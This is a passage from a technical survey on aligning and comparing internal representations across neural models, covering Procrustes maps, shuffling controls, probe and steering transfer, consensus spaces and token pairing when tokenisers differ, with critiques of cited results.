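Even a rotation can overfit badly. Given 100 pairs of unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a rotation can map one set almost exactly onto the other, with a squared error of about 1% of the total. This is possible because random vectors in so large a space are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths. On new pairs, the error is about 200%, twice that of predicting the average. The fit must therefore be checked on held-out inputs, which should come from different documents because neighbouring tokens resemble each other. The bases U_A and U_B used for principal angles should also be computed from held-out inputs.

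*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* originally had a subtle leak because the baseline it subtracted from each test summary included that summary. This made the distances between matching summaries almost zero (0.0000 to 0.0001). After the correction, they were between 0.004 and 0.028. The identification results still held, but the original distances were meaningless.

Shuffling the pairs measures how much agreement the procedure produces when the inputs don't correspond. The researcher scrambles which input in A goes with which in B, refits the map, and recomputes the angles. Scrambling only the evaluation pairs is not enough, since the map would still be fitted to the true pairs. If the anchors fall into groups, such as topics, shuffling within each group gives a stricter test of whether the models share structure beyond the groups.

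Replacing Q with a random rotation gives the angles expected from unrelated subspaces. In their robot study, Vasilev and Nayak used both random rotations, which kept the variances and randomized only the orientation, and shuffling, which tested whether the matching state agreed better than some other state. The random subspaces must also have the same dimensions as the real ones. For subspaces inside a single model, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) draws 1,000 random pairs with matching dimensions and uses the fifth percentile of their smallest angles as its threshold.

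Of the two references, the random rotation is much easier to beat. It involves no fitting, whereas the real result does.

### Three LLaVA models

A comparison of three vision-language models shows how large the difference between the controls can be. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied how such models respond when an image differs from what is typical, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. In a supplementary analysis, they took the leading 256 principal components of the 4,096-dimensional activations at image tokens in layer 20, fitted a Procrustes map on the paired images, and measured the mean principal angle.

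| Models | True pairing | Shuffled pairing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-1.5 | 16.7° | 26.8° |
| LLaVA-NeXT and BakLLaVA | 17.6° | 25.1° |
| LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA | 16.2° | 24.3° |

With a random rotation, the mean angle was 77.6°, the same figure the Wachter distribution gives for unrelated 256-dimensional subspaces at this width. Fitting the map to scrambled pairs lowers the angle by more than 50°, and using the correct pairs lowers it by only another 7° to 10°. The fitting itself is therefore the main reason the models look almost identical when compared with the random rotation.

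The reason lies in the matrix that the fit decomposes. Let aᵢ be the ith principal component of model A and sᵢ the length of its vector of scores over the anchors, with bⱼ and tⱼ the same for model B. Then

X_AᵀX_B = Σᵢⱼ sᵢ tⱼ rᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼᵀ,

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Shuffling reduces every rᵢⱼ to noise but leaves sᵢ and tⱼ alone. Terms that join a leading component of A to a leading component of B are still by far the largest, so Q still sends A's leading subspace close to B's. Shuffling scrambles which direction goes where *within* the subspace, and principal angles between whole subspaces ignore that.

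In an extreme case from the toy models, A's inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 are paired with B's inputs 3, 4, 1 and 2. The refitted map sends A's leading component to B's third axis, 90 degrees from where it should go. It still maps A's plane exactly onto B's plane, so both principal angles are zero. The mistake does show in the squared error of the fit, which rises from 0 to 64.

This problem is worse when there are few anchors. With 257 anchors, the leading 256 components would span the same space as the centred anchors. Q would then map one span exactly onto the other, making all 256 angles zero for practically any pairing. Vankadaru and DuTell used more anchors than that, but in their main experiments similar 256-dimensional subspaces accounted for 71% to 98% of the variance, so any fit was bound to match them roughly.

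The angles were probably also measured on the same conflict images used to fit the bases and the map. The description of this comparison mentions no separate inputs, although the paper uses held-out data in other experiments. The shuffled fits had the same advantage, so the gap of 7 to 10 degrees is more trustworthy than the angles themselves. The gap is evidence of some real correspondence, though part of that may come from the image encoder, since all three models use the same type.

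Single directions transferred much less well. For each image, Vankadaru and DuTell took the difference between the output vectors of the two candidate answers, a direction that pushes a model from one answer towards the other. They applied the fitted map to this direction and compared the result with the target model's own direction. The cosine similarity was 0.01 to 0.04, compared with 0.016 for random directions. Adding the mapped direction shifted the target's preference by 0.21 to 0.52 logits (the raw scores behind a model's output probabilities), which was 9% to 22% of the shift produced by the target's own direction. Random directions had almost no effect, so a small part of the direction's effect did transfer.

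This is consistent with the small angles, because only 26% to 29% of the length of these answer directions lay inside the 256-dimensional subspace. In squared length that is 7% to 8%, barely more than the 6% expected for a random direction. The directions lay mostly where the images varied little, so there was little variation to use in fitting the map.

### One space for many models

With many models, pairwise maps become unwieldy and can be inconsistent, since mapping from A to B and then from B to C may not give the same result as mapping directly from A to C. A consensus space avoids this by giving each model a single map into one shared space. The map from model i to model j is then TᵢTⱼᵀ, where Tᵢ is model i's rotation into that space, and going through an intermediate model gives the same result as mapping directly.

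Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, build a shared space by repeated Procrustes fits. They pad the narrower models' activation matrices with zeros to a common width and average all the matrices to get a starting template. They rotate each matrix towards the template, average the rotated matrices to get a new template, and repeat until the template stops changing. The procedure reaches a local optimum, so a different starting template could give a somewhat different space.

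The shared space was tested on held-out inputs by taking an activation from one model and checking whether its nearest neighbour among another model's activations came from the same input.

| Models | Held-out inputs | Correct match | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 image classifiers | 5,000 | 64% to 87% | 0.02% |
| 12 language models | 300 | 55% to 97% | 0.33% |

This is good evidence that rotations recover real correspondences, since a map fitted to scrambled pairs couldn't identify the right input. It doesn't mean that the aligned activations are nearly equal, and the average correlation between models along each dimension was only 0.35 to 0.58. A match only requires the right input to be closer than the alternatives, and there were just 299 alternatives for the language models.

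Unlike a list of principal angles, a consensus space also shows which inputs the models agree on. Saha and colleagues found closer agreement on typical, uncluttered photographs than on ambiguous ones. The ranking of images by agreement was similar across very different groups of trained models, but largely unrelated to the ranking from untrained networks.

It is less clear whether a consensus map works better than separate pairwise maps. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reduced five models to 100 principal components each and fitted a consensus with the same kind of procedure. At the final layer, mean accuracy over the 20 ordered pairs was 0.91 and 0.93 on two sets of inputs, compared with 0.82 and 0.85 for pairwise maps. But the paper compares its consensus rotations with unconstrained pairwise linear maps, so the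 gain may come from restricting the maps to rotations rather than from the consensus. The consensus did better only at the final layer and the embedding layer, and the paper attributes the embedding-layer result to shared words in the inputs.

### Describing inputs by their anchors

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2022, use anchors without fitting a map. They replace each activation x with its cosine similarities to the activations a₁, …, aₙ of the anchor inputs:

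r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₙ)).

Taking an input's cosines with n anchor inputs gives n numbers in the same order for any model, whatever its width. Rotating one model's activations doesn't change these numbers because rotation preserves cosines. Suppose a new input has the activation (3, 4, 1) in toy model A and so (−4, 3, 1) in model B. With inputs 1 and 3 as anchors, its cosines are (0.98, 0.20) in both models.

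Stretching one coordinate changes the description. If model B's third coordinate were five times larger, the description of the same input would become (0.71, 0.71). Relative representations therefore assume that the models differ only by a rotation and perhaps an overall scale. A Procrustes fit makes much the same assumption, but researchers can detect a failure from the error it leaves. With relative representations, they have to check by comparing the two models' descriptions of the same inputs.

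Centring is important here too, because if all the activations share a large component, their cosines are all close to 1 and the differences between inputs nearly disappear.

Both models' relative representations lie in the same n-dimensional space, so one can run PCA on each and compute principal angles between the resulting subspaces. Those angles describe the space of anchors and can differ from angles in either model. For example, ten near-identical anchors count the same direction ten times and make it look dominant. The shuffling control still works if one shuffles the order of the anchors in one model.

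A probe trained on one model's relative representations can run directly on another's. Steering is harder because it requires a vector to add to the target model's activations. Recovering that vector from n anchor similarities means finding one whose cosines with the target model's anchors match them. The cosines don't determine the vector's length or, with fewer anchors than dimensions, its component outside the anchors' span.

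## How well a fitted map works between separately trained models

A Procrustes fit always returns a rotation, even for two models that have nothing in common. A rotation can map one model's centred embeddings exactly onto the other's, up to an overall scale, only if the two models' tables of dot products between those embeddings are proportional. Proportionality is also sufficient, because dot products completely determine the shape of a cloud of points. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it equals 1 exactly when such a rotation exists. Separately trained models score below 1, often well below, so any rotation between them is an approximation. Recent experiments give a fairly good idea of where the approximation holds.

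### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that neural networks are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality", which they compared to Plato's ideal forms. Part of their evidence was that as vision models and language models get larger, data points that are close together in one kind of model are increasingly likely to be close together in the other.

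Most of that evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. This method finds each input's k closest inputs in each model and computes the share that appears in both lists. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, point out that Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models holds only for the neighbour measure.

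Every text can have the same nearest neighbours in two models even when no single rotation aligns the models' embeddings. Suppose model A places tight, evenly spaced clusters of texts about sport, law and cooking along a line in that order, and model B places them in the order law, sport, cooking. If the arrangement inside each cluster is the same, every text has the same nearest neighbours in both models. But law and cooking are one step apart in A and two steps apart in B, and a rotation can't change distances, so it can't align the two models.

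Critics have since further weakened the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that greater width and depth inflate CKA, and that only the agreement between local neighbourhoods survives a properly calibrated baseline. Shang and colleagues cite another 2026 test in which even that agreement fell substantially on larger sets of inputs. The hypothesis may still be right in some form, but it doesn't justify assuming that a rotation will map one model's space onto another's. Studies that fitted a rotation and tried to use it provide better evidence.

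### Models trained on different languages

Zhou and colleagues compared nine small language models, each trained on a single language, with no shared text, vocabulary or weights. But the models shared an architecture, with 125 million parameters and a width of 768. For each of the 36 pairs of languages, the researchers ran up to about 5,000 translated sentences through both models and fitted a map on 80% of them. On the rest, they mapped each sentence's activation from one model into the other and checked whether the closest activation there belonged to its translation.

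| Map at the final layer | Translation found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.26 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.69 |
| Affine map | 81.4% | 0.44 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.46 |

Guessing among about a thousand candidates would succeed roughly 0.1% of the time, so the raw coordinates were useless. A single rotation recovered most of the matches. The affine map and the neural network reconstructed the activations more accurately than the rotation but found fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these maps lower the error by rescaling some axes more than others, which distorts the angles used for retrieval.

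At the final layer, CKA fell as the grammatical distance between languages grew. It was 0.82 between English and German but 0.64 between Chinese and Arabic. CKA averaged 0.71 among five larger models from separate research groups, each with about a billion parameters, compared with 0.18 when the sentences were mismatched.

The rotation is less accurate than the 88.7% suggests. In the middle layers, retrieval matched English sentences to their French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic translations 92% to 99% of the time. But at layer 8, the norm of the error matrix was 0.79 to 0.93 times that of the target activations, so the squared error was 62% to 86% of the target's squared norm. Retrieval can succeed despite such errors, as it did in the consensus space of Saha and colleagues.

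Between 68% and 74% of the error lay outside the target's 50 leading components. By the figures above, that part equals at least 42% of the target's total squared length, which is probably more than the target's own activations have in those directions. If so, predicting zero in those directions would be more accurate than using the rotation. Low variance doesn't mean that later layers ignore a direction, so Zhou and colleagues go too far when they call this error functionally unimportant because the target hardly uses those directions. The measurement supports an approximate rotation between the leading parts of the two spaces, but not much beyond them.

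### Probes across 30 pairs of models

A probe is a harder test than retrieval, because it depends on one direction and not on the whole activation. Alpman and Altun took probes from each of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, moved them to the other five, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so they report the share of the above-chance part that survives:

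(AUROC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the target's own probe − 0.5).

The table below shows medians for the probes that transferred best, which use the difference between the two class averages. The first four rows cover 12 pairs among the first four models.

| Task | Target's own probe | Transferred probe | Above-chance part kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from Anthropic's hh-rlhf data | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
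| Unsafe requests and safe lookalikes (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| True and false statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |
| Sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.71 | about 75% |

The result held up when Alpman and Altun added models from two more developers. On the 18 new pairs, the probes kept 87% to 99% on the first four tasks.

Some of these tasks are easy, however. On XSTest, the transferred probe did no better than a probe trained on at most four labelled examples from the target model. Matching the transferred probe took 19 to 21 examples on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 on the maths problems. The transfer still involves more than vocabulary. On XSTest, a word-frequency classifier scored only 0.59 and a small text-embedding model 0.73, compared with 0.97 for the transferred probe.

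Sycophancy differs from the other tasks because its label depends on the model as well as the input. A prompt counts as positive if the target model changes its answer to agree with the user. Two models can respond differently to the same prompt, so a perfectly transferred probe would still make mistakes. For the class-average probe, Alpman and Altun attribute 31% of the loss to label disagreement and 69% to the direction itself. On a subset where the user's stated opinion opposed the correct answer, label disagreement explained almost all of the loss. With only 32 underlying claims, neither split is very reliable. Logistic probes, the usual kind, dropped much more, from 0.82 to 0.62.

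### Why maps that fitted better transferred worse

Alpman and Altun also tried five maps more flexible than the plain rotation, including a whitened rotation, ridge regression (a linear map with a penalty on large weights) and neural networks. With 600 anchor sentences, all five matched held-out anchors more closely than the plain rotation did, with average cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 against 0.60 for the rotation. But probes transferred less well with all five, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 against 0.88. The rotation still came first with 20,000 anchors, at 0.89, so too little data was not the reason.

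Their explanation is that ridge regression shrinks some directions more than others. It multiplies its prediction along each direction by roughly s/(s + λ), where s is the variance of the anchors in that direction and λ is the penalty. Take two identical models whose activations have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along the other. With λ = 10, ridge regression multiplies the first axis by 0.91 and the second by 0.09. The squared error is under 2% of the total, so the fit looks excellent. But a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.55, 0.07), which is 46 degrees from its original direction. A Procrustes fit would return the identity and leave the probe unchanged.

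The variance in real anchor sentences is about this uneven. The top quarter of directions held 97% of it, but 20% of the squared length of the TruthfulQA probe and 40% of that of the maths probe lay in the other three quarters. Ridge regression shrank the lowest-variance quarter about seven times as much as the top quarter. Fitting a map on neutral text does little to preserve directions that matter to a probe but hardly vary in the text.

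A rotation preserves lengths, but it may still map a direction in one model to the wrong direction in the other. Alpman and Altun computed the principal components of each source model's activations within a class, then measured how well each component's scores on held-out inputs correlated with those of its mapped counterpart. Components with higher variance matched better in every combination of model pair and task. The rank correlation between variance and agreement was 0.44 to 0.59 for the first 12 pairs.

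This also explains why the class-average probes did best. Logistic probes and similar classifiers divide by the variance within each class, which gives extra weight to low-variance directions, where the models agree least. On TruthfulQA, gradually removing this variance correction raised the share kept from 28% to 86%.

The result of a principal-angle comparison therefore depends heavily on k, the number of leading directions compared. Suppose that, after mapping, the ten leading directions of two models of width 4,096 lie 20 degrees apart and the remaining directions align only at chance level. The mean squared cosine is then 0.88 at k = 10, 0.11 at k = 100 and 0.25 at k = 1,000, while the chance levels are 0.002, 0.02 and 0.24. The rise between k = 100 and k = 1,000 is due entirely to the higher chance level. Depending on k, a researcher could report that the same two models are nearly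 identical or almost unrelated.

Transfer can also be good when the angle between two probes is large. On the maths problems, the cosine between the mapped probe and the target's own probe was only 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees, but the mapped probe kept 95% of the above-chance performance. As with the multiple-choice probes described earlier, nearly perpendicular directions can give similar scores because activations don't spread equally in all directions. The maths result is a modest success, since the target's own probe reached only 0.79.

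### Shared and private subspaces

If agreement is concentrated in some directions, we can try to separate those directions from the rest. Shang and colleagues did this with 25 vision models and 19 language models. They reduced each model's activations to a common number of principal components, whitened them, and fitted one rotation per pair of models. On held-out inputs, they compared the two models' activations for the same input (positions) and the vectors from one input's activation to another's (displacements). Between language models, the average cosine was 0.36 for positions and 0.73 for displacements. Between untrained networks, the average cosine for displacements was near zero.

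Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between inputs more than the inputs' locations. But their position measure adds each model's average activation back after alignment, and this average cancels when one input is subtracted from another. Without it, the two measures would nearly coincide. For centred activations a and b and two unrelated inputs i and j, the dot product (aᵢ − aⱼ) · (bᵢ − bⱼ) is on average twice aᵢ · bᵢ, and the squared lengths also double, so the cosine stays about the same. The gap between 0.36 for positions and 0.73 for directions therefore mostly reflects the averages. Centring the data before computing principal angles removes these averages, so 0.73 is the relevant figure. The same measure gave 0.31 between vision and language models.

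To find the shared subspace, Shang and colleagues rotated all the models into one consensus space, averaged the cross-covariance matrices of every pair, and computed the eigenvectors of the average. The leading eigenvectors span the shared subspace, along which the aligned models vary together, and the trailing ones span what the paper calls the private subspace. When both subspaces had the same number of dimensions, a linear classifier classified the content of images much better from the shared subspace than from the private one.

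Any set of models would produce leading and trailing eigenvectors, so the procedure can rank directions by agreement but can't show that a boundary separates shared directions from private ones. Shang and colleagues interpret the private part as the special capabilities of each model. It may also contain a lot of noise, because whitening gives weak directions the same variance as strong ones. Comparing the trailing directions across two separate samples of inputs would help distinguish these capabilities from noise.

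### Weaker results

An informal experiment posted on a forum points to much less agreement. It compared six language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 10,000 web texts, using a version of CKA corrected for sample size. Two Llama models reached 0.91 at their best-matching layers, but models from different families reached only about 0.2. Probes transferred well between the two Llama models. Probes transferred between a Gemma model and a Qwen model were 71% accurate for topic, 64% for toxicity and, for sentiment, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

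The choice of map explains only part of this. The Gemma and Qwen models have different widths, so the experiment used ridge regression and other unconstrained linear maps, but in Alpman and Altun's tests ridge regression lowered scores by just a few points. Model size, the choice of layer and the type of text may all have contributed. The result also comes from a single pair of models, and a map fitted to the topic task's own data did worse (50%) than one fitted to general text, which suggests a problem with the fitting.

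The low CKA is easier to reconcile with other results. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports a CKA of 0.76 between late-layer activations in models from different families, but only after averaging each word's activation over many contexts. Averaging removes what is specific to a single text, and the models may differ most in those text-specific parts of the activations.

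*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) challenges the assumption of a shared space with a more carefully controlled experiment. The researchers trained 40 models of 310 million parameters with the same architecture, tokeniser and source of English text. Some learned only English, and others English plus one of eight other languages. For each pair of models, they fitted a rotation on 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as the direction from "white" to "red". In all 32 comparisons, a bilingual model and an English-only model differed more from each other than did two English-only models with different random seeds. The extra difference averaged 0.386 for contextual activations and 0.014 for input token embeddings.

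Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that aligning the inputs doesn't align the representations the model computes from them. But their measure can't test the rotation, because it takes the dot product of a concept vector with a contrast direction from the same model, and rotating both leaves that product unchanged. Accordingly, they report the same disagreement to three decimal places for a rotation fitted to token embeddings and one fitted to contextual activations, even though the fitting errors are 0.041 and 0.194.

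These measurements are closer to the condition at the start of this section, that an exact rotation requires the dot products within one model to match those within the other. Adding a second language made the dot products in the middle layers match less well. The values 0.386 and 0.014 aren't directly comparable, because longer vectors give larger projections, but the peak in the middle layers remained after scaling every vector to length one. The lists of nearest neighbours barely changed, with an excess disagreement of 0.015 ± 0.016. Each bilingual condition had only one random seed, so the result for any single language is uncertain, but the overall pattern is still a good reason to fit and test a map at the layer where it will be used.

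### When a direction has the same effect in both models

A well-fitted map, a shared subspace and a direction with the same causal effect in both models are three different findings. Ridge regression fitted Alpman and Altun's anchors well but transferred their probes poorly. The LLaVA models in the previous section had leading subspaces only about 17 degrees apart after mapping, but their answer directions matched barely better than random directions. Even a probe that transfers perfectly shows only that a property can be read from both models. Testing whether a direction has the same effect in both requires intervening on it.

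*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* starts from effects instead of activations. For each word, it computes the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. This direction is

v = Jᵀu,

where u is the word's vector in the output matrix and J describes how a small change at this layer changes the final layer, averaged over many contexts. To a first approximation, adding a vector δ to the activations changes the word's score in proportion to v · δ.

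After a Procrustes fit, the word directions of two language models had a similarity of 0.77 in the late layers, compared with 0.40 when the words were shuffled before fitting. The 0.40 must come largely from the flexibility of the fit, because CKA, which involves no fitting, was 0.78 for the true pairing and 0.002 for the shuffled one. Some of the agreement also comes from the output matrices, which have a CKA of 0.64 on their own.

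The steering test is more persuasive. For 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, the researchers fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to move the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. Adding a direction for "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared the moved direction's side effects on 2,499 other words with those of the target model's own direction. The rank correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers, and zero or below for the shuffled fit. Ridge regression did better, at 0.85, and a whitened rotation did almost as well as ridge.

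That reverses the ranking in the probe study, probably because these maps were fitted to word directions and tested on other word directions, whereas Alpman and Altun fitted theirs to ordinary sentences and then applied them to probes that lay partly in directions where the sentences hardly varied. Stretching seems to help when the anchors resemble the vectors being mapped.

The 0.78 measures how well the moved direction imitates the target model's own direction, not how similarly the two models respond. When each model was steered with its own direction for the same word, the side effects agreed at only about 0.45. The effect was weaker still across data types. Moving a word direction from a language model into an image classifier raised the matching class by 23% as much as the classifier's own direction did.

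Zhou and colleagues transferred whole activations from the English model to the German one. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", took the activation at the country's name, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model's run on a question about another country. The first country's capital (here, Paris) became more likely in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the inserted activation came from the German model itself and about 50% for random vectors with the English activations' mean and covariance. Across five target languages, the rotated activations succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases. These results show that the rotation transfers content, but any increase in probability counted as a success, so the German model may not have answered "Paris". They also chose the layer at which to start inserting partly by how well the rotation worked there. With a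 fixed layer, the figure for German was 80%.

Sparse autoencoders can test a fitted map on thousands of directions at once. Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. To use the small model's autoencoder on the large model, they mapped the large model's activations down, encoded and decoded them, and mapped the result back up. Between Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, this left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained, clearly worse than an autoencoder trained on the large model. Part of the loss is unavoidable because the activations pass through the smaller model's space, so no map can recover directions outside the corresponding subspace of the larger model.

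Some directions transferred much better than others. In the GPT-2 pair, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for particular subjects tended to transfer either well or badly. For steering the Gemma models to reply in another language, the transferred vector worked nearly as well as the target model's own vector for some languages and hardly at all for others. An average over many directions can hide these differences.

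Chen and colleagues also followed a feature that switched off an attention head in the small GPT-2 model. When moved to the medium-sized model, the feature still switched off one head, but it also switched another one on.

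## When the tokenisers differ

Pairing two models' activations token by token fails when the models split a text differently, and most model families have their own tokeniser.

### One sentence, two sets of rows

A tokeniser has a vocabulary of possible tokens and a rule for cutting text into them. Suppose tokeniser A has "1989" in its vocabulary, but tokeniser B has to split it into "198" and "9".

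| Row | Tokeniser A | Tokeniser B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In | In |
| 2 | 1989 | 198 |
| 3 | the | 9 |
| 4 | wall | the |
| 5 | fell | wall |
| 6 | | fell |

Row 5 of the first activation matrix belongs to "fell" and row 5 of the second to "wall". The matrices also have different numbers of rows.

Finding a subspace within one model doesn't require pairing its rows with another model's. PCA uses the covariance matrix, which is a sum over rows, so their order doesn't matter. Two models with inherited coordinates can therefore be compared without pairing, as long as both samples contain the same kind of text. The tokeniser still has a small influence, because a number may be four tokens, and so four rows, in one model but only one in another.

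A Procrustes fit needs paired rows, because X_AᵀX_B multiplies row i of one matrix by row i of the other. Canonical correlations and CKA use the same product.

Cutting the longer matrix to length and pairing rows by position still leaves some correlation, because neighbouring tokens share a topic, a language and a style. Suppose two models have identical scores along some direction, and a share f of the variance comes from a component that is constant within each text, while the rest varies independently from token to token. Correct pairing gives a correlation of 1, and pairing that is off by one or more tokens gives f. Mispairing therefore preserves most of the correlation along directions for topic and removes most of it along directions for particular words, so the fitted map will favour features that change slowly through a text.

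The two usual checks do not reliably catch this error. Principal angles between large subspaces change little when the pairing is bad. In the LLaVA comparison, shuffled pairs still gave about 25°. Shuffling tokens across the whole collection also destroys the shared topics, so position-paired data will easily score better than that control. Shuffling tokens within each text is a better control for this error.

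### Matching windows of text

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, needed 100 million correctly paired activations to train a sparse dictionary on two models at once. Their algorithm moves through both token sequences together:

1. Skip tokens with no content, such as whitespace and special markers.
2. Turn the current token of each model back into text. If the texts match, pair the two activations and move on.
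3. If they don't match, add the next token to whichever window has the shorter text, and compare again.
4. Once the windows match, pair the activations at their last tokens and continue after both windows.
5. If the windows can't grow any further, stop and keep the pairs found so far.

For the year, the algorithm first compares "1989" with "198". The second text is shorter, so the algorithm extends its window with the next token, "9", and the two windows match. It then pairs A's activation at "1989" with B's activation at "9" and discards the one at "198". Sometimes both windows have to grow. If one model splits "abc" into "ab" and "c" and the other splits it into "a" and "bc", the windows don't match until both contain "abc".

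Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this method on 1,000 texts for each of two model pairs. The method reached the end of 99.2% of the texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1% for GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model. Most of the 17 failures were chats, often containing curly quotation marks, emoji or the box-drawing characters found in program output. The success rate measures only whether the text matched, which is a much weaker condition than the paired activations holding the same information.

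*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) extends the algorithm to four models with about one to two billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The algorithm keeps lengthening the window with the shortest text until the text in all four windows matches, ignoring differences in case, spacing and Unicode form. If any window exceeds 16 tokens, it drops the rest of that chunk of text.

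In a run that produced 4 million matched positions, 99.92% of chunks aligned to the end. Matching was usually trivial because 93% of windows contained a single token in every model. Seven of the nine failures involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text, where some tokenisers split a single character into several tokens. The other two involved 17-digit strings, which exceed the cap because Qwen3 and Gemma use one token per digit. The texts were English web pages chosen for educational quality, so the failure rate would probably be higher for other languages.

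A window can end only where every tokeniser has a boundary, so adding a model can merge windows but never split them. Here the matched positions were still 91% to 93% of each model's tokens.

The matched activations had a lot in common. A linear map from one model's activations to another's, fitted to 1.7 million positions, explained 61% of the variance on average. Ognev and colleagues also trained one sparse dictionary for all four models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. It explained 96.6% as much variance as dictionaries trained separately. When features were selected for each model independently, the median correlation between a feature's activity in two models was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for the best matches between separate dictionaries. The shared dictionary had an advantage because its training objective directly rewards this agreement, but randomly re-matching the features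 gave correlations near zero.

Translating activations through the dictionary explained 73% of the variance, compared with 61% for the linear map. However, the dictionary method rescaled each translated code to the size of the target model's own code at that position, which the linear map was not given. In an earlier version of the experiment, replacing this rescaling with one learned scale per model lowered the score from 0.602 to 0.545, so perhaps half of the dictionary's advantage comes from the extra information.

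### Other ways to pair, and what they lose

Matching tokens by character offset is simpler. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) pairs each token of one model with the first token of the other that ends at the same character or later. Suppose tokeniser A keeps "1989" whole and tokeniser B splits it into "198" and "9". Starting from A, "1989" is paired with "9", as in window matching. Starting from B, both "198" and "9" are paired with "1989", so the activation for "1989" appears twice, once opposite an activation computed before the last digit was available. Keeping only pairs whose tokens end at the same character removes such mismatches and gives essentially the same pairs as window matching.

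Another option is to keep only words that are a single token in every model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* found that models agree more about common words than rare ones, and the trend persisted when it applied this restriction as a check. But tokenisers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones, so the restriction selects the words on which models agree most, which is a reason not to rely on single-token words alone.

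Using only shared strings can also leave very few anchors. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) compared models on strings that all their vocabularies shared. Adding one model with a vocabulary of 30,000 mostly non-Latin tokens reduced the shared set from 3,471 strings to 152. After centring, 152 anchors determine a map in at most 151 dimensions.

Taking the last token of each word keeps rare words in the comparison. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that models assemble a representation of the whole word at its last token. *TokAlign++* (2026), which matches tokens between vocabularies, got better results from the last token's activation than from an average or a maximum over tokens. Using the last token discards anything stored only at the word's earlier tokens, and it needs word boundaries, which are unclear in Chinese or in computer code.

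Whole-sentence averages avoid token pairing altogether, but they blur individual words and reduce each text to one row. They also depend on length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, describe each token's activation as a shared vector μ plus independent noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Averaging n tokens leaves μ alone and divides the noise variance by n. For two unrelated texts with m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

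1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖².

In the simulation, d = 4,096, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 10, so ρ is about 41. The expected cosine between two unrelated texts is 0.20 if each has 10 tokens and 0.71 if each has 100. In four code models, the ratio of token counts alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how close other programming languages seemed to Python. Those comparisons were between languages within one model, but the arithmetic applies to any average.

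Centring removes μ and with it the inflated cosines, but texts of different lengths still don't count equally. Under the same assumptions, the squared distance from the centre is ten times as large for a 10-token average as for a 100-token average, so short texts would dominate both the principal components and the map. Using texts of similar length avoids this. A single early token can also dominate an average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of about 1.000 between random words for this reason.

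Mitra and Kumar instead recommend CKA on matched tokens, and they cite a value of 0.9997 between English and French in Mistral-7B as evidence of real convergence. They computed CKA separately for each pair of sentences, using only tokens with the same spelling in both, sometimes as few as three. Independent noise with 4,096 dimensions would score about 4,096/4,099, or 0.999, on three inputs, so the 0.9997 is not evidence of convergence.

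Zhou and colleagues tried three pairing methods on their single-language models. The figures are averages over 36 language pairs and four collections of translations.

| What each row represents | CKA, correct pairs | CKA, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence, plain average | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Sentence, later tokens weighted more | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Word, matched by a word aligner | 0.36 | 0.03 |

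Agreement was half as high for words as for sentences. Some of the drop must come from errors in the automatic word aligner and from words with no exact translation. The rest may come from context-specific detail that averaging removes. Shuffled words probably scored lower than shuffled sentences because there are many more words. Sentence averages are reasonable for comparing how models represent topics, but high agreement between them doesn't justify moving a token-level probe between models.

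### The same text can still get different processing

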